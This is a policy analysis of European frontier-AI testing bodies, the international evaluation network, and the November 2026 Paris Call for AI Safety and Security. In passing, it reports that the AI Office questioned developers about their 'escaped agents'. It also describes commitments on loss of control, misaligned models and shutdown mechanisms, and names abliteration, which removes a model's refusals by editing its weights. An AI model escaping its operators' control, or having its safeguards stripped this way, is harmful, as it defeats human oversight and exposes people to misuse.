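### The case for several testing bodies

The best argument for having more than one team is that teams catch each other's mistakes. In the network's first trial, Singapore's low maths score was caused by its test setup, not the model. A single institute might have published that score without finding the error. Teams can only catch such errors if they show each other their code and logs. If two institutes publish different scores and keep everything else secret, governments can't tell which score to trust.

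Teams can also specialise. ANSSI and BSI know about intrusions, LNE knows about measurement, and another member state may have the best laboratory for dangerous pathogens. Bitkom asked for the German institute to have a research mandate distinct from those of existing bodies, which would reduce overlap. But specialisation leaves fewer people to replicate results. If four teams each take one risk, nobody checks their results, but if they work in pairs, two of the four risks go untested. A reasonable compromise is to specialise first and repeat only the tests whose results might lead to an order against a provider or a public warning.

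Secrecy is the reason for keeping national institutes that governments are least likely to give up. The *Franco-German Joint Paper on Digital Sovereignty* (June 2026) opens with a note that defence and national security are the sole responsibility of the member states. An EU institute could hire people with security clearances, but national authorities would still issue the clearances and decide what those people could see. ANSSI is likely to tell BSI things that it wouldn't put in a document for 27 governments. Tests that depend on such information will probably exist only in national institutes, if at all.

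The events of 2026 cast some doubt on the theory that several bodies would also be better protected than one against losing access to a model. After the American order of June, ten European institutes would have lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 just as quickly as one. A few days later, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partnership" on frontier models with AI executives (The National, *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*, 2026). However, Anthropic reportedly gave neither Britain's institute nor ENISA early access to Mythos 5.1.

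As an invented example, suppose each European body has a 50% chance of reaching its own agreement with a developer, independently of the others, and there is a 20% chance of an American order that blocks them all. One body then has a 40% chance of access (0.8 × 0.5). With three bodies, the chance that at least one has access rises to 70% (0.8 × (1 − 0.5³)), but adding more bodies can never raise it above 80%. The real gain is probably smaller, because agreements are not independent, and a developer that turns down the French body has a reason to turn down the German one too. Europe also gains little if the one body with access may not share what it finds.

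### The case for pooling

The most obvious problem with having many institutes is staffing. If each of the 27 member states wanted a team of ten frontier-model testers, they would need 270 people, about as many as work at the entire British institute. The AI Office has struggled to fill far fewer posts. Some national teams would hire people the AI Office can't, such as researchers who won't leave Grenoble or Munich, or specialists who already work for a security agency. Otherwise, governments would mostly outbid each other for the same candidates.

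Institutes also have fixed costs, which they must pay before running any tests. In another invented example, a secure building, computing power and a core team cost €10 million a year, and each serious test costs another €500,000. Four institutes with €15 million each would have €5 million left for tests, enough for ten each and 40 in all. One institute with the whole €60 million could run 100, or 80 if its building and core team cost twice as much. Its advantage would be smaller if some of the four could borrow a building their state already owns, or if the single institute took years to set up.

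For each request, a developer's lawyers have to settle with the government who can see the model, where the computers are and what happens to the results. ENISA waited about three months between Anthropic's offer and its first tests, partly because of the American ban. A company might go through that once or twice for Europe, but is unlikely to do so 27 times. It may also prefer the institute with the weakest conditions and then tell the others that a European government has already tested the model.

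Small countries would fare worst if Europe relied on national institutes. At the British institute's cost of roughly €300,000 per employee, a team of 20 would cost €6 million a year, or about 7 cents per inhabitant in Germany and about €10 in Malta. Large countries also get AI companies' attention more easily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had a bilateral meeting with President Macron at the June G7 summit, which France hosted. Few smaller governments could expect such a meeting. People in small countries use the same models, and a criminal with an AI model can attack a Maltese bank as easily as a German one.

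The participating governments accept some of this in principle. In their November *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on the Dutch government's website, they say that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. It is harder to settle who would give up a building, a budget or a seat.

### One institute, a hub or a Franco-German core

The simplest way to get a single EU institute would be to enlarge the AI Office's safety unit. The think tank Pour Demain has proposed more staff for the Office, although it wanted a bigger regulator, not a new institute. All 27 states would benefit equally, and developers would deal with one team. But the Office would still hire slowly and could still fine the companies it wants to learn from. A separate EU agency could avoid the second problem, but Parliament and the member states would have to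 pass a law to create it, and EU agencies generally hire under much the same staff rules as the Commission.

In a hub, the AI Office would obtain the model and choose which risks to test, and national teams would run the tests they are best at. The closest thing to an official proposal is the AI Act's provision for testing support structures and outside experts. French and German cyber specialists could run the hacking tests, a defence or health laboratory could run the biological ones, and every state could send a native speaker to grade answers. A second team would repeat any test whose result might lead to a recall. States could protect their secrets, because each team could bring its own exercises and take them away afterwards. The weakness is that the Office would depend on people it doesn't employ, whose employers could call them back in the middle of a test.

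The French and German governments proposed a Franco-German core in July 2026. It needs no new law and could start almost immediately. Both states have strong cyber agencies and are used to sharing secret information with each other. But for now, both teams would be made up of staff borrowed from other bodies, and the other 25 member states would have no guarantee of hearing the results.

The core also has a conflict of interest. The governments that direct the two institutes also back the European Frontier AI initiative. If it produces a powerful model, INESIA and AISI Germany will be testing something that their own governments paid for and want to succeed. Their engineers may test it honestly, but people elsewhere will find a good result easier to believe if the AI Office or a third country has repeated it.

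The hub looks like the best arrangement, mainly because it gives small states the results without large ones having to hand over their secrets. The core could grow into the hub if France and Germany let others in, as Inria and DFKI say they will do at their research centre. As a cheap trial, INESIA, AISI Germany and the AI Office could each run the same hacking and safeguard tests on one open-weight model, which they can do without the developer's permission, with graders from a few countries that have no institute. If the three teams then published their scores and explained the differences, a small state such as Slovenia would learn as much as France.

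## Who speaks for Europe, from the first network meeting to the Paris Call of November 2026

If INESIA, AISI Germany and the AI Office ran such a trial together, they would probably present it to the international network, where they don't have equal standing. France and the European Union have each had a seat since the network first met, in San Francisco in November 2024. The AI Office represents all 27 member states there, so France is represented by both its own seat and the EU's. Germany doesn't have its own seat yet and is represented only through the AI Office.

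### Europe's seats in the network

The network started with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. All except Kenya had backed the Seoul statement six months earlier, as had Germany and Italy, which were not among the ten. France joined before it had an institute, so membership evidently did not require one.

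The United States was the network's first chair. When the members met in San Diego in December 2025, they adopted the present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became the coordinator. They dropped the word "safety" from the name, as the American and British institutes had already done. The new name fairly describes the members' earlier work, which was mostly comparing methods of measurement. It also makes the network look less like a place to negotiate policy, which may have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay.

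The network is based on a political statement and has no power over its members. It has no publicly known voting rules, but its members tend to list unsettled questions separately, which suggests that it works by consensus.

In a body like this, a second European seat gives France another chance to object, but not a second vote. More usefully, it gives France a chance to write a first draft, as INESIA did when it took on the question of scarce resources. An extra seat makes it only slightly harder for the other members to agree on a text. If each of ten members independently has a 5% chance of blocking a given sentence, the sentence survives about 60% of the time (0.95^10). Adding Germany as an eleventh member would lower that to about 57%.

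Germany intends its institute to take part. EU bodies and member states would then hold three of eleven seats, and Italy, which also signed in Seoul, could reasonably ask for a fourth.

### What the duty of sincere cooperation requires

EU law allows a member state to join an international body alongside the Commission, but it limits what the state may do there. Under Article 4(3) of the Treaty on European Union, the Union and its member states must help each other carry out the Union's tasks, and member states must refrain from anything that could jeopardise the Union's objectives. This duty of sincere cooperation also binds the Commission.

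The EU's Court of Justice has applied the duty strictly. In 2005 Greece proposed to the International Maritime Organization a way to monitor whether ships and ports followed security rules that were already part of EU law. The Court ruled in 2009 that Greece should not have acted alone, even though the EU was not a member of the organisation, because the proposal could have led to new international rules in a field where only the EU could act.

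Sweden lost a similar case in 2010. It had proposed adding PFOS, an industrial chemical, to a global treaty on pollutants, despite the member states and the Commission having a common strategy not to propose it yet. Although the Union and its members shared the power to act in this field, the Court found that Sweden had undermined their united representation.

Neither case fits the network very well, because its guides to prompts and automated judges are not binding. France may test models, publish the results and tell the other members that it thinks the AI Office's scoring method is poor, and its engineers don't need Brussels to approve their opinions. National security also remains each state's sole responsibility under Article 4(2), which gives ANSSI a good argument for sharing a finding with only the British institute.

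France would probably breach the duty if it promised a developer lighter supervision in return for access, because supervising models is the Commission's job. It would also face legal difficulty if it signed a binding agreement with a non-EU country about that supervision, since only the Union can conclude agreements that may affect its common rules. If the Commission and the 27 governments agreed on a common line before a network meeting, for example in the AI Board, the Swedish case suggests that France would have to respect it. No common line on testing methods is publicly known, so France has had little chance to breach the duty by departing from one.

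Technical guidance can gain legal weight later. The recommendations of the International Organisation of Vine and Wine are not binding, but EU wine law referred to them. For that reason, the Court ruled against Germany in 2014 and allowed the Council, where the national governments sit, to set a common position for the member states that belonged to the organisation. If the AI Office began to judge developers' tests by the network's guide, the Council might want similar control over what France and Germany say about the next edition. But the rule in the wine case covers only bodies set up by an international agreement, which the network currently is not.

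### The Paris summit and the Security Council

France hosted the Paris summit of February 2025 and had a new institute to show. France, Germany and the EU all backed the final statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, as did China and India, but the United States and Britain refused. American Vice-President JD Vance attacked excessive regulation in his speech, and the British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal sufficiently with national security. The EU was therefore united, but it disagreed with its two most experienced partners in AI testing. The institutes of both countries continued to work with France and the AI Office in the network.

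France chaired a UN Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that month that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic addressed the meeting. The chair rotates monthly, but its holder has considerable influence over which subjects get a special session. Only states can be members of the Council, so the Commission couldn't have chaired the meeting, and Germany had no seat that year.

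EU law is unusually specific about how member states must act on the UN Security Council. Article 34 of the Treaty on European Union requires those with a seat to keep the other member states and the EU's foreign policy chief fully informed. They must also defend the Union's positions and interests, without prejudice to their responsibilities under the UN Charter. If the Union has defined a position on a subject before the Council, they must ask for the foreign policy chief to be invited to present it. In 2026, these rules applied to France, Denmark, Greece and Latvia.

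No disagreement between France, Germany and the Commission over this session has become public. France's seat let a European government put AI safety on the agenda of a body where the EU can't have a seat of its own.

### An American declaration without France

The Indian news agency IANS reported in *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) that the United States and 16 other countries endorsed a science initiative called the Kyoto Vision in early October 2026. At least six of these countries are EU members: Bulgaria, Cyprus, Germany, Greece, Italy and Poland. France did not sign. The Commission did not sign either, since the endorsements came from countries.

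Germany joined the declaration and France did not, but the declaration has little to do with testing. Its aims are to use AI to speed up scientific discovery, give researchers more access to advanced computing, and try out new ways of funding science. Germany can support these aims without contradicting INESIA or the AI Act. France has given no known reason for staying out, and at least 17 other EU states did the same.

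### What the Paris Call commits its signatories to

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is a better test of European unity because it concerns the evaluation of frontier models. President Macron gathered about 50 people, in person and by video, on 9 November 2026. The declaration they discussed contains three sets of commitments.

In the first set, on evaluation, governments, researchers and developers commit to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards, tools and methods, according to the text published by the Government of the Netherlands. They want to focus on dangerous misuse, particularly for cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from increasingly autonomous or misaligned models, including loss of control.

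According to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, this framework will draw on the international network's work. But in the text itself, the signatories only "recognize the role" that the network can play in making methods and results easier to compare and more accessible to countries in different regions. They give it no task or money. Of the network's ten founding members, only Canada and France are certain to have signed.

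The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. It could contain instructions for attacking a model to find its weaknesses, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress test results. For a supervisor in a country without an institute, this may be the most useful promise in the declaration. But the signatories don't say who decides what is sensitive. If each decides for itself, developers will have a commercial reason to classify only their bad results as sensitive. The signatories also haven't named a host for the repository or set a deadline.

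The second set is about responsibility. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. They will support tests by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", which gives a reluctant company several grounds for refusing. They also acknowledge the danger of abliteration, a technique that removes an open-weight model's trained refusals by altering its weights.

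Governments recognise that the law must make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage in another country. In February 2025, however, the Commission had announced that it would withdraw its proposed directive on AI liability. New EU product liability rules, which were due to apply from December 2026, do cover software, and this narrows the gap between the governments' position and the Commission's.

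The last set is about incidents. The signatories want rapid alert systems and a common classification of incidents. They also want timely information about serious cyber incidents, failures to control an AI system, and early signs of serious harm. They will explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help. Governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The AI Act already requires much of this in the EU. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them and report serious incidents to the AI Office. For these companies, the Call mainly adds the repository and an explicit promise to build shutdown mechanisms.

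The signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". This wording fits badly with the EU's division of powers. Read literally, it means France has endorsed national oversight of models that only the Commission may supervise. More likely, the text needed general terms because it had to suit Canada and Bahrain as well as France, and a national authority could "recognise" standards from Brussels.

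Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the Call is too weak, and points out that it contains no shared limits on risk. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. The French presidency, as quoted by ABC Color, called it the first declaration to bring together companies' commitments to an international response to the risks of the most advanced models. That description is generous, because sixteen companies had already made safety commitments in Seoul in 2024, and the signatories of the Paris Call cite those commitments. Google and Meta were among the sixteen but did not sign the Paris Call.

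### Who attended and who signed

Reports disagree on the number of governments and companies, partly because some of them count participants and others count signatories.

| Count | Governments | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Attended, according to ABC Color | France and eight invited leaders, plus the US Treasury secretary | Executives of seven |
| Signed, according to the Prime Minister of Canada | Six | Ten |
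| Signed, according to the Government of the Netherlands | Nine | Nine |

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as the signatory countries. The ten companies that signed are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil-society and research organisations also signed, including LawZero, the AI safety organisation led by Yoshua Bengio.

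The Dutch list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out Sakana AI, a Japanese company. Its nine governments are France and the eight whose leaders attended, so Dutch officials may have worked from a list of participants. The three additional governments could also have signed overnight, since the Canadian list was still being updated, according to the page it appears on. But Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies on the evening of 10 November, more than nine hours after the Dutch page appeared.

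10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) confirms that Prime Minister Andy Burnham joined the discussion but doesn't mention a signature, which a government would normally want to announce. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, called for more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Her remarks don't show whether Japan signed. The safest count for the first two days is six governments and ten companies.

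The published texts also differ by at least one word. In the Canadian version, the participants call for quick results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version also list "verification". That item matters most to testers because it means someone other than the developer checks the developer's claims. The governments may have published different drafts.

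Germany and the Commission appear on none of the lists. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* (2026) asked in a subheading whether France was bypassing the EU and noted that the list of participants included no official EU representatives. An official from Brussels or Berlin may have listened without being named, but neither the Commission nor the German government had a public role. It isn't known whether Macron invited either.

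The Commission may have had legal reasons not to sign the Paris Call. In 2016 the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's decision to sign a non-binding memorandum with Switzerland because the Council hadn't approved the text. To sign for the EU, the Commission would probably have needed the Council's approval first, whereas a president can sign immediately. The timing was also awkward, because the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal questions about their escaped agents three days before Macron hosted the heads of both companies.

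Germany's absence is harder to explain, because the two governments had agreed in July to coordinate their evaluations. Germany's institute was only ten weeks old, which might explain a lack of technical input but not the lack of a signature. The German company Black Forest Labs did sign.

No visible quarrel followed the Paris Call. On 13 November all 27 leaders met in Dublin for their first summit on AI, where Estonia and Finland argued for a common EU arrangement for responding to serious AI incidents, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026). Finland had signed the Call four days earlier and evidently saw no conflict between it and a common EU arrangement. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen attended a technology summit at the Élysée on 2 December, according to HotNews.ro's *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii*. Her attendance makes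 a serious rift less likely, but it doesn't show that she supported the Call, because the summit was about industrial projects.

### Different signatures and different positions

In mid-November another American declaration seemed to reverse the Paris line-up. The United States and nine partners, none of them in the EU, signed the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission would probably sign the following week. The American official quoted didn't mention France.

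The signatories promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technologies, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Their broad definition of these technologies includes software and knowledge. If it also covers model weights, the declaration could influence which governments American developers trust with those weights, and France would have reason to regret not being a signatory.

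| Event | France | Germany | Commission or EU | Evidence of a split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris summit, February 2025 | Hosted and signed | Signed | Signed | None |
| UN Security Council, 23 September 2026 | Chaired | No seat | No seat | None public |
| Kyoto Vision, October 2026 | Did not sign | Signed | Not a signatory | Different choices on science policy |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Hosted and signed | Not on any list | Not on any list | Different choices on evaluation, reasons unknown |
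| San Francisco Declaration, 15 November 2026 | Not named | Expected to sign | Expected to sign | Unclear, and about supply chains |

In the last three rows, governments other than France and the United States seem to have decided on each text separately rather than siding with either country. The Netherlands signed the Paris Call and was also expected to sign the San Francisco Declaration. Japan backed both American texts and joined Macron's discussion.

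A documented disagreement requires two European parties to take incompatible positions on the same question, as happened in November 2023. France, Germany and Italy argued in a joint paper that developers of foundation models, as general-purpose models were then often called, should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The European Parliament wanted binding rules, and the final AI Act has them. The dispute was about substance, and France and Germany were on the same side. Nothing as clear has come to light in the five cases from 2025 and 2026.

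The Paris Call comes closest, because Europeans failed to act together on the subject that INESIA, AISI Germany and the AI Office share. But we can infer little from a missing signature without knowing the reason for it, and neither Germany nor the Commission is publicly known to have objected to the Call.

### How several seats help, and how they can hurt

Europe has clearly gained people from having more than one seat in the network. French and AI Office engineers each did part of the work in the joint tests. They could have done this in one delegation, but an EU delegation led by the AI Office might not have included a French benchmark, and France might have been less willing to provide one.

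Europe also gains national leaders who can host talks. Macron was able to bring the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic into a discussion with the leaders of eight other countries, and the US Treasury secretary joined even though his government didn't sign. The Commission has plenty of influence over companies, but it can't easily assemble such a group because companies will consult their lawyers before accepting an invitation from their regulator.

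More votes would matter at the G20, where France, Germany, Italy and the EU all have seats. Britain takes over the presidency in 2027 and wants to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says that Britain's AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. The G20 also works by consensus, but four European members asking for the same change to those standards will be harder to ignore than one. If they ask for different changes, Britain can accept the one it prefers and still say truthfully that it listened to Europe.

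Britain is also offering its institute's expertise to other countries. Germany has already turned to Britain as well as France. A small EU state that wants a model tested might get better help from Britain than from France, and get it sooner, but the AI Office might learn nothing from the test. The risk is therefore not only that outsiders choose which European body to work with. EU governments may also seek help outside the EU, which can be sensible for an individual government.

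Developers have already had a choice of European bodies, but no public evidence shows a developer or foreign government using one European evaluator's conditions to get better terms from another. Such bargaining would take place in private, however, and AISI Germany has existed for only a few months. Anthropic's offer to ENISA isn't an example, because the Commission was negotiating on ENISA's behalf.

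The United States and China might not consult Europe on how to test advanced AI systems. In November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary who had joined Macron's discussion, said the two countries would use their talks at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen to work out how to share testing methods. VOA, which relayed his remarks from Reuters, added that an emergency mechanism for reporting serious incidents, under discussion since September, was not yet working. If the two countries agree on test methods, most developers will have to use them. European institutes would have a better chance of influencing those methods if they could offer one well-tested alternative instead of three.

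The Paris Call could make that harder because France has promised to publish its findings in a standard format that doesn't exist yet. If France designs the format with Canada, Finland and the other signatories while the AI Office develops another for developers' reports under the AI Act, INESIA may have to write up every test twice, and the results may again be difficult to compare. France could avoid this by taking a draft to the network, where the AI Office has a seat, and to the AI Board, where Germany has one. The Call also remains open for signature, so the AI Office and Germany could still join before anyone settles the format.
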